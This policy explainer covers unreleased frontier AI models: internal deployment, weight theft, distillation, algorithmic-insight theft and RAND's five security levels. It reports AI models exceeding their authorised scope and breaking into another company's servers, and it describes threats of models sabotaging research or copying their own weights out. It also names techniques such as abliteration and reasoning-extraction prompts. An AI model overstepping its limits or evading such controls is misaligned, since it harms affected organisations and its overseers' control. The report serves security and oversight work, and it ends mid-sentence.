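# Unreleased frontier AI models: theft, internal misuse and outside oversight

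## What an internal frontier model is and why it matters before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. An internal model is one that its developer has trained but not made available to the public. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have working versions of frontier models weeks or months before their customers do, and some versions never go on sale.

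The gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells can be large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so outsiders have to take most of it on trust.

### From training to release

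A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them a little at a time. The model is first trained to predict text well. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's consent.

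During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints let engineers restart after a fault, compare versions, or train an earlier version differently. One training run therefore produces multiple models, any of which somebody could run or copy. A test result applies to the checkpoint that was tested, and the model may perform differently after further training.

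The developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and puts filters around it. A version without that training or those filters, called a helpful-only model, complies with whatever the user asks. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), explains that companies keep such versions from the public to prevent misuse. Staff still need them, because a tester learns little about whether a model can plan a cyberattack if it refuses to try.

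A model generally goes from training to internal testing, then to use by the company's own staff, and then to release with safeguards in place, though these stages overlap in practice. Stix and colleagues point out that a company can put a model to work before its safeguards exist. Because safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, staff have a reason to prefer the version without them. Internal use can last a long time, and OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before customers got it.

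An internal model may also have much wider permissions than a released one. A model that reviews the company's code might be able to read the company's training methods, alter datasets or start jobs on its computers. Stix and colleagues described this as plausible, but they found no public evidence of what permissions internal models hold.

### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Most of the difficulty with this definition comes from the word "exclusively". The definition draws on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that contrasts use by the developer with external deployment "either publicly or to private customers".

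A model is clearly internal if only the company's staff use it. For example, Meta used TestGen-LLM to generate code for Instagram and Facebook but did not release it. A model is still clearly internal if some of its users are other AI systems working inside the company.

An outside contractor who tests the model is harder to classify. A literal reading of the definition would end internal deployment as soon as the contractor logs in, because the developer no longer has exclusive access. But the contractor is not a customer. The contractor works for the developer and returns the results to it, and it would be odd if hiring one tester made the deployment external. It is more sensible to treat the test as internal deployment for as long as the contractor uses the model only on the developer's behalf. Calling it internal should not obscure the fact that more people could now misuse or leak the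 model.

Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, was deployed externally under the International AI Safety Report's wording, because Anthropic gave selected companies access to it in April 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else, which makes this a restricted release. The separate term is useful because "unreleased" can mean either that the public has no access to a model or that only its developer uses it.

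### Why companies hold models back

Developers often delay a release for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished tests or safeguards that do not work yet, but they may also withhold a model because it is dangerous. The clearest recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, which greater capability would not obviously fix. Shelving a release also leaves the weights where they were and does not by itself stop staff from using the model. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic now ask whether the strongest models should ever be released publicly.

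A company may also keep a model internal because it is expensive to run. Serving millions of customers takes computing power that the company could use for research, so such a model may be worth more to its developer than to its customers.

Stix and colleagues put most weight on competition as a reason to keep models in-house. If the first company to reach human-level AI stands to take most of the market, a company gains little by showing rivals its progress and a great deal by using its best model to do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Income from selling access could come to look small by comparison. Safe Superintelligence is the most extreme case, since it plans to have a single product, a safe superintelligence, and would probably keep every earlier model in-house. Companies that depend on sales can have the opposite incentive. Mills's sources feared that executives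 would put profit first and release models that should be held back.

Governments can ask for delay too, for instance to test a model themselves or to protect their own systems before others have access.

Outsiders often can't tell why a company hasn't released a model. Anthropic describes the Claude model behind its mathematical work in August 2026 as an "unreleased research version". That suggests a tool for the company's own staff, but Anthropic could be keeping it internal because it is dangerous, costly or unfinished.

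### What the mathematics has established

Mathematics gives outsiders an unusual view of unreleased models, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Four announcements between August and November 2026 drew on such models, and the outside checking varies a good deal among them.

The August result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which encode how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound while trying. Earlier work had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Anthropic announced a proof that at least 67.2 per cent do. Two of the company's own mathematicians validated the paper, and Claude also wrote a version that a computer can verify. Scientific American reported that outside mathematicians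 were impressed but insisted that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The public dispute since then has been about where the method came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their approach. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins, although Scientific American noted that OpenAI's full solution followed a similar method. Neither man's statement is an outside check of the proof. Even if the proof is sound, the dispute matters for judging the model, because it bears on how much the model found without help.

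OpenAI followed in October with 722 manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs, and cautioned that the others could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* warned in November that confirming them could take some time. Human experts are not yet keeping up with this output. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) set the AI proof of that hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full conjecture, apart from other recent AI proofs because human experts had worked through it.

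Then, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. He had worked on it with Claude, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every step of an argument. This claim has had by far the most thorough outside examination. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared a day later, certifies the proof on four grounds:

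- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the library's statement, and not some easier claim under the same name.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. They ran on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

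Using different checkers matters because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Individual mathematicians also ran their own checks. According to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 modules and examined the axioms on which the theorems depend.

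So the theorem looks secure. Formal recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. No one fully understands the argument yet, either. Alpöge admits in his note that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

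Claude's role in the proof is much less certain than the proof itself. The announcement did not name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mills says it was an unreleased research version. Alpöge chose the general approach and credits Claude with the crucial steps, but a Lean checker cannot verify who contributed what.

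It is also unclear what the result implies about danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had made a vast stock of enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives equal weight to the possibility that this kind of skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A proof is good evidence that someone inside a company has a very strong mathematical tool, but weak evidence about whether the same model could run a cyberattack, or would try to.

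### Why testing before release can come too late

Most company safety policies of the mid-2020s focused on testing models before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in January 2025, argues that this is too late. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys make sense because the main danger is to customers, who encounter the product only after it goes on sale. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, from the moment it exists. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before they are used.

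METR names three ways these models can lead to harm. Thieves can steal the weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees can misuse a model they have access to. And the model can act in ways nobody intended, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, possibly even during training. A company can end misuse by its staff by switching the model off, but this doesn't protect the weights, which remain worth stealing for as long as the company stores them.

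METR regards testing before release as necessary but not sufficient. It also asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast what their next model will be able to do, and secure the weights of their current models before training stronger ones. It wants companies to disclose how they manage these risks, though it concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft.

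The argument establishes when risk can begin, but not how large it is. For a weak model, the risk may be negligible. Calling the third route speculative was fair in early 2025 but became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under internal test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such events to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Anthropic now accepts the basic point. A spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

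Stix and colleagues add a fourth route, the undisclosed acceleration of AI research. If a company's models do much of the work of building their successors, the company could get far ahead of its rivals, and of any regulator, before outsiders noticed. A model that quietly distorted experiments could also pass flaws on to its successors.

This work seems to be well under way, judging by the companies' own figures. Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at over 80 per cent in May 2026. That is a steep rise, though slower than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in March 2025, when he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Transformer reported that OpenAI had disclosed a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its computing power used to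 write internal code with AI.

The share of code a model writes is an imperfect measure of its role in research, because people may still decide which experiments to run. In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure that role more directly, and estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the exercise. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and according to Help Net Security more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene.

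## What can be stolen: weights, behaviour and research methods

A thief can steal three things from an AI company. Copying the weights gives the thief the model itself. Collecting a large number of the model's answers lets the thief train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. The thief can also take algorithmic insights, which are the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Keeping a model unreleased protects it well against distillation, because outsiders can't use it to collect answers, but does much less to protect the weights or the insights.

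| What the thief takes | Access the thief needs | What the thief can then do | Does keeping the model unreleased prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The computers that hold the weights, or a person who can reach them | Run the whole model, alter it and remove its safeguards | No |
| Behaviour, through distillation | The ability to send the model many questions and read its answers | Give another model some of the same skills | Mostly |
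| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, conversations, or staff who know the methods | Train better models, or train them more cheaply | No |

### Weights

The weights of a trained model are effectively a single computer file. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, anyone who obtains that file is in the same position as if they had trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief can steal the file before anyone has started using the model.

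Releasing a model makes little difference to whether its weights can be stolen. A company that sells access to a model lets customers send questions over the internet and keeps the weights on servers it controls. Serving many customers may require copies of the weights in more data centres, so keeping a model internal could leave a thief with fewer places to attack, but the weights could still be stolen from wherever they are stored.

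Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were slightly more cautious in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), writing that stolen weights could let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in "some (though not all) cases". One likely obstacle is software, since the weights are useless to someone who doesn't know how the model combines them. A skilled team could probably rebuild the necessary program, and an intruder who can reach the weights may be able to copy the program too.

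The developer's safeguards give little protection once the weights are stolen. Filters are separate programs that check questions and answers, so a thief can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, but a thief can undo it. Some users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this through "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". A thief who took a helpful-only version would have no refusal training to undo.

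In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When the company tried to analyse the attack with Claude, the model's safeguards wrongly blocked the work as an attempted hack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A thief with a stolen copy of Claude would also be free of such blocks, and would have a stronger model to use for harm.

The developer also can't cut off a thief's access to the model. Anthropic could ban the accounts of people who used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, because their requests passed through its systems. It couldn't block someone running a stolen copy on other computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models safely.

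The thief still needs computers to run the model. Companies generally don't publish the size of their frontier models, but a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill a terabyte of memory. That is more than a typical AI chip can hold, so the thief would need a server with several chips linked together. A well-funded criminal group could buy or rent one. Running thousands of copies at once, for example to search for software flaws or do AI research, would take a large data centre, so a government could do far more with the stolen weights than a small gang could.

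Small groups can also steal the computing power. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Financial Times story, describes criminals and state-linked hackers who break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the companies' expense. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said one case involved a Chinese cyber-espionage group. Underground markets also sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. A stolen account is worth much less than stolen weights because the AI company can close it, though some sellers promise a free replacement.

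A stolen copy of a model does not improve unless the thief can train it further, so its value falls as better models appear. Stealing an unreleased model is worse in this respect because the thief would start with a stronger model than the developer's customers have.

### How distillation works

In distillation, people send a large set of questions to a powerful model, the "teacher", and collect its answers. They then train a second model, the "student", on these questions and answers, gradually adjusting its weights to make it more likely to give the teacher's answers. With enough examples, the student can often handle similar questions that it has never seen. Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, and the student can have a completely different design.

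In Senate testimony in April 2026, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, traced distillation to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for image and speech systems. Originally, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible answer. For example, if the teacher gives a picture 90 per cent for "cat", 9 per cent for "dog" and 1 per cent for "car", the student learns that the picture shows a cat and also that cats look more like dogs than like cars. A customer of a frontier model usually sees only the finished text, so each example carries less information. Toner says people now commonly use distillation to make synthetic training data, which needs only the text.

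A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it can teach the student model a method as well as a result. Companies often hide this reasoning to prevent that, though they may not always succeed. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that security researchers at Xint claimed a flaw in an OpenAI process let them move reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

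Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, yields less than stealing the weights. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run, so a distiller has to decide which skills to copy and collect answers that display them.

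Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because a student trained only on answers to coding questions has seen no examples of refusing to help with a weapon. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the warning, and the student's developer can add safeguards.

Distillation requires a model's answers, so a company can prevent most of it by giving outsiders no access to the model. An intruder or employee could still query the model from inside. A restricted release gives outside organisations access that they, or someone who breaks into their accounts, might abuse. A company may also publish some of an internal model's work, as OpenAI did with its 722 mathematical manuscripts. Anyone can train on those, though they cover a narrow subject and are few compared with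 the millions of exchanges in a large distillation campaign.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, announced a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accused six firms of extracting billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from American frontier models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives these details of the allegations:

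| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and Grok 4 | Training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Training Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen at customer service and multi-step tasks |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, other Claude models and Gemini | Training M2 |
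| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Step 4 at coding and multi-step tasks |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly hid their activity by spreading requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers. Some used "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access cheaply and bypass restrictions on customers' locations. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also described prompts that asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, as a way to recover reasoning the provider had hidden.

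MiniMax allegedly switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, holding a model back delays distillation until its release but gives almost no protection afterwards.

The agencies said that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government directed them. SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. The Next Web reported that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

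The agencies went further, writing that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. This could be true even if distilled answers made up a small share of the training data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even a hundred billion distilled tokens would be less than one per cent of the total. But distilled answers are most useful in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches specific skills with much less data, so they could account for a large share of a model's ability to write code or solve problems.

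DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the American models it allegedly distilled, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out months later, so they can only have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, saying it left out the cost of distilled data. They may be right, but distilling models that came out after V3 can't have lowered the cost of the original V3.

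American companies had made similar accusations before. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused three of the same firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in over 16 million exchanges. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House memo making a similar accusation in April. The American companies are well placed to detect a campaign because they can see the traffic on their own systems, but they also compete with the firms they accuse.

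Whether any of this counts as theft is disputed. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and that developers use it in many countries. Toner says major AI companies let academics distil their models as long as the results don't compete with their products. The American complaint is about false accounts, broken terms of use and the scale of the copying. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. American AI companies face a related complaint at home from artists, writers and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

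The agencies recommended that providers look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that hit their usage limits immediately, and share what they find. They also suggested giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a customer suspected by mistake would have no way to know.

### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are worth stealing because better methods reduce the computing power developers need. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were three years out of date would need about 23 times as much computing power to get the same result. A stolen secret would close only part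 of that gap, because the estimate includes advances that researchers published.

A thief needs more resources to use a stolen insight than to use stolen weights, because training a model with it takes chips, data and skilled staff. A criminal gang would have little use for a better training method, but a rival company or a government with its own AI programme could apply it to every model it trained from then on.

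Insights are also much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep the weights on a few secured servers and watch what leaves them, but its methods are in source code, documents, chat messages and its researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give an insight away. Leaks can be accidental, for example if an employee says too much in a conference talk or over a drink.

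The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard it can be to identify the theft of a research method. OpenAI was accused of hearing about someone else's approach and adopting it, not of copying a file. One group can explain an approach to another in a few sentences, but two groups can also arrive at it independently, so an outsider may never be able to tell which happened.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways, in nine categories, to obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Technical controls alone can't deal with these.

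The RAND study proposes five insight security levels, or ISLs, each matched to one of those five classes of attacker. They are cumulative:

- ISL1 and ISL2 mostly consist of basic security and established business practice, such as giving people only the information they need for their work.
- ISL3 adds formal classification of information, programmes to detect insider threats, divided computer networks and checks on suppliers.
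- ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people or computers hold a complete insight. But researchers make progress partly by discussing their work with colleagues, and strict compartments stop many of those discussions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity at the top two levels to be sharper for insights than for weights, and they say some of the measures might be impossible without government help.

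Protecting research insights also requires protecting the weights, because someone who steals the weights may be able to work out some of the methods used to produce them. A company might still defend its weights against highly capable states and its insights only against much weaker attackers, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

The framework describes what protection would probably require and leaves companies to decide which insights to protect. It rests on expert judgement and published research, so it can't guarantee that a company at ISL4 would keep out a determined state. Keeping a model unreleased doesn't replace these measures, because staff know the methods before training finishes and can leak them either way.

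### The record of thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. News coverage in autumn 2026 does not appear to include one either. The report's finding is now a year old, and this section could be missing a little-publicised incident from the months in between.

Outsiders have obtained weights without permission in at least one well-known case. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. Meta had already given the leaked weights to people outside the company. Nobody is known to have broken into Meta's systems, which may be why the International AI Safety Report does not treat the leak as theft. A company that hands over weights in a restricted release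 still runs this risk, because any recipient could leak them.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's AI technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, also concerns knowledge. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing trade secrets. They alleged that while working at Google, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, and that he had secret ties to Chinese companies at the time. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. They were more about the machines that train models than the training methods, but they belong with insights because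 a rival would use them to build its own systems.

The International AI Safety Report also mentions a break-in to Microsoft's email systems. Emails can contain insights, but the break-in is not evidence that anyone stole a model.

### Why a theft could stay hidden

A frontier model's weights may have been stolen without the theft appearing in this record. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The attackers most capable of stealing weights are probably also the best at concealing the theft. The International AI Safety Report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

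A company that discovers a theft may also say nothing, because it has to think about investors, customers and regulators. OpenAI told its staff about the forum intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later. The thief may prefer silence too. An intelligence agency could use a stolen model in its own work for years without giving outsiders reason to suspect it. The LLaMA leak became public because the person responsible wanted everyone to have the weights.

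The lack of public cases is fairly reassuring about theft by criminals but is only weak evidence against theft by intelligence agencies, which would probably be more likely to stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a theft has happened. If a theft by a state had an 80 per cent chance of staying secret, the lack of public cases should lower the estimate only to about 17 per cent. If a theft by criminals had a 10 per cent chance of staying secret, perhaps because they would try to sell the model or demand a ransom, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent.

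The distillation campaigns also provide some indirect evidence that the Chinese companies accused of running them don't have a stolen copy of Claude. If the American accusations are right, these companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. They would have had much less reason to do that if they already had its weights. An intelligence agency could still have a copy and not share it with them.

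## The five security levels for model weights

How well a company needs to protect its weights depends on who might try to steal them. Measures that stop a lone criminal may do little against an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), proposed a scale that lets companies and governments discuss this in the same terms. It has five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The numbers correspond, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop an OC3 attacker and anyone weaker.

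The original scale covers only the theft of weights, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted it to research methods. The original applies to unreleased models, whether in training, in research or in internal use, as well as to models on sale. Nevo and colleagues leave it to others to decide which level a given model needs. Those people would have to consider how dangerous the model is and whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere.

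### The attackers

Nevo and colleagues define each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation:

- OC1, amateurs: one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2, professionals looking for easy targets: one capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3, criminal syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or someone who already works at the company.
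- OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies: 100 people with varied skills, a year and up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications.
- OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states: 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion.

A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang but starts with access that the gang would have to gain. *Securing AI Model Weights* puts both in OC3 on the grounds that defending against either takes a similar investment.

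The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company could therefore face either class from the same country, depending on how much that country's government wants the company's model. The company has no reliable way to find out how high a priority it is.

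### How thieves could reach the weights

Nevo and colleagues compiled 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, which they call attack vectors, and sorted them into nine categories. They drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The others included government security specialists, people from the security industry and experts on insider threats.

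"Securing AI Model Weights" lists attacks for which there is evidence that someone has used them successfully against a real system. It also includes a few that several experts said had happened but for which no public evidence existed, and some newer attacks, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. They imagined an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection as the victim. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. This table gives one example from each category, with the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1:

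| Category | Example | Weakest class scoring above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | Using a known flaw in software that the company has not updated | OC1 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | OC1 |
| Undermining the access control system | Exploiting a programming error in the login system | OC3 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding another copy of the weights in a less secure place | OC1 |
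| AI-specific attacks | Distilling the model from its answers | OC3 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Tapping a communication line | OC3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Breaking into a building with weapons | OC4 |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with equipment that the company buys | OC2 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | OC3 |

As a rough rule, a measure against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so protection against bribed staff first appears at SL3. The lists of measures were then adjusted in further rounds with the experts.

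This method treats an attack with a 15 per cent chance of success as infeasible. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but each score describes only one operation.

The scores are also much less certain for states than for criminals. The experts mostly agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do and disagreed more about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on public cases would therefore be too low.

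### The levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND did not give a date for every level, so the last column draws on its remarks about particular measures.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | How soon, as of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls, multi-factor login, commercial security products | No date, but modern cloud services already provide much of it |
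| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews | No date, but mostly existing best practice |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access, restricted ways to use the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | No date for the whole level; many of its main measures within about a year |
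| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage, specialised hardware, protection of the weights during use, vetting of investors | No date; protection during use not yet ready for production |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted suppliers | Not possible; key measures might take five years |

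The one-year figure comes from a list of eight urgent recommendations, most of which RAND expected to take about a year if a company made them a priority. Several belong to SL3, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and starting an insider-threat programme. The list also includes confidential computing, an SL4 measure in which special hardware protects data while a chip is processing it. RAND warned that this would be harder than the rest. Following all eight recommendations would be a good start, but it would not automatically bring a company to SL3, which has dozens of other requirements.

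Attackers can use whichever route to the weights is least protected, so excellent software security does not make up for an unguarded door or a forgotten copy of the file. RAND therefore advises companies to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before spending heavily on the next. But a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years may have to start early on the measures that take longest.

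The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and argued mostly about details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

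### An example: from SL3 to SL4

A company that fully meets SL3 may be slightly more secure than most frontier developers. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but noted that none of this information was public.

A criminal gang tricks one of the company's researchers into giving up her password. The gang can now pose as her, but her account can use the weights only through a program designed to make copying them difficult. Sensitive actions need someone else's approval, and automated systems watch for unusual behaviour. If the gang gets past one layer of protection, it should still face a second, independent one.

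The same measures should stop the researcher from stealing the weights herself. A company at SL2 would be much more exposed to her. RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 should handle and called them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

The company should not expect to stop a standard operation by a major intelligence agency. Such an agency is much better than a gang at some kinds of attack. The experts gave OC3 attackers a score of 2 and OC4 attackers a score of 4 for direct access to a large supply of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. An agency with enough zero-days might defeat both of the company's layers.

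The agency can also try attacks that the gang realistically can't. Eight attacks score 1 for OC3 and more than 1 for OC4. They include getting the agency's own candidate hired, evading the controls on a building's entrances, and picking up signals that computers accidentally give off. A ninth attack, military takeover, scores above 1 only for OC5.

To reach SL4, the company would have to change several things:

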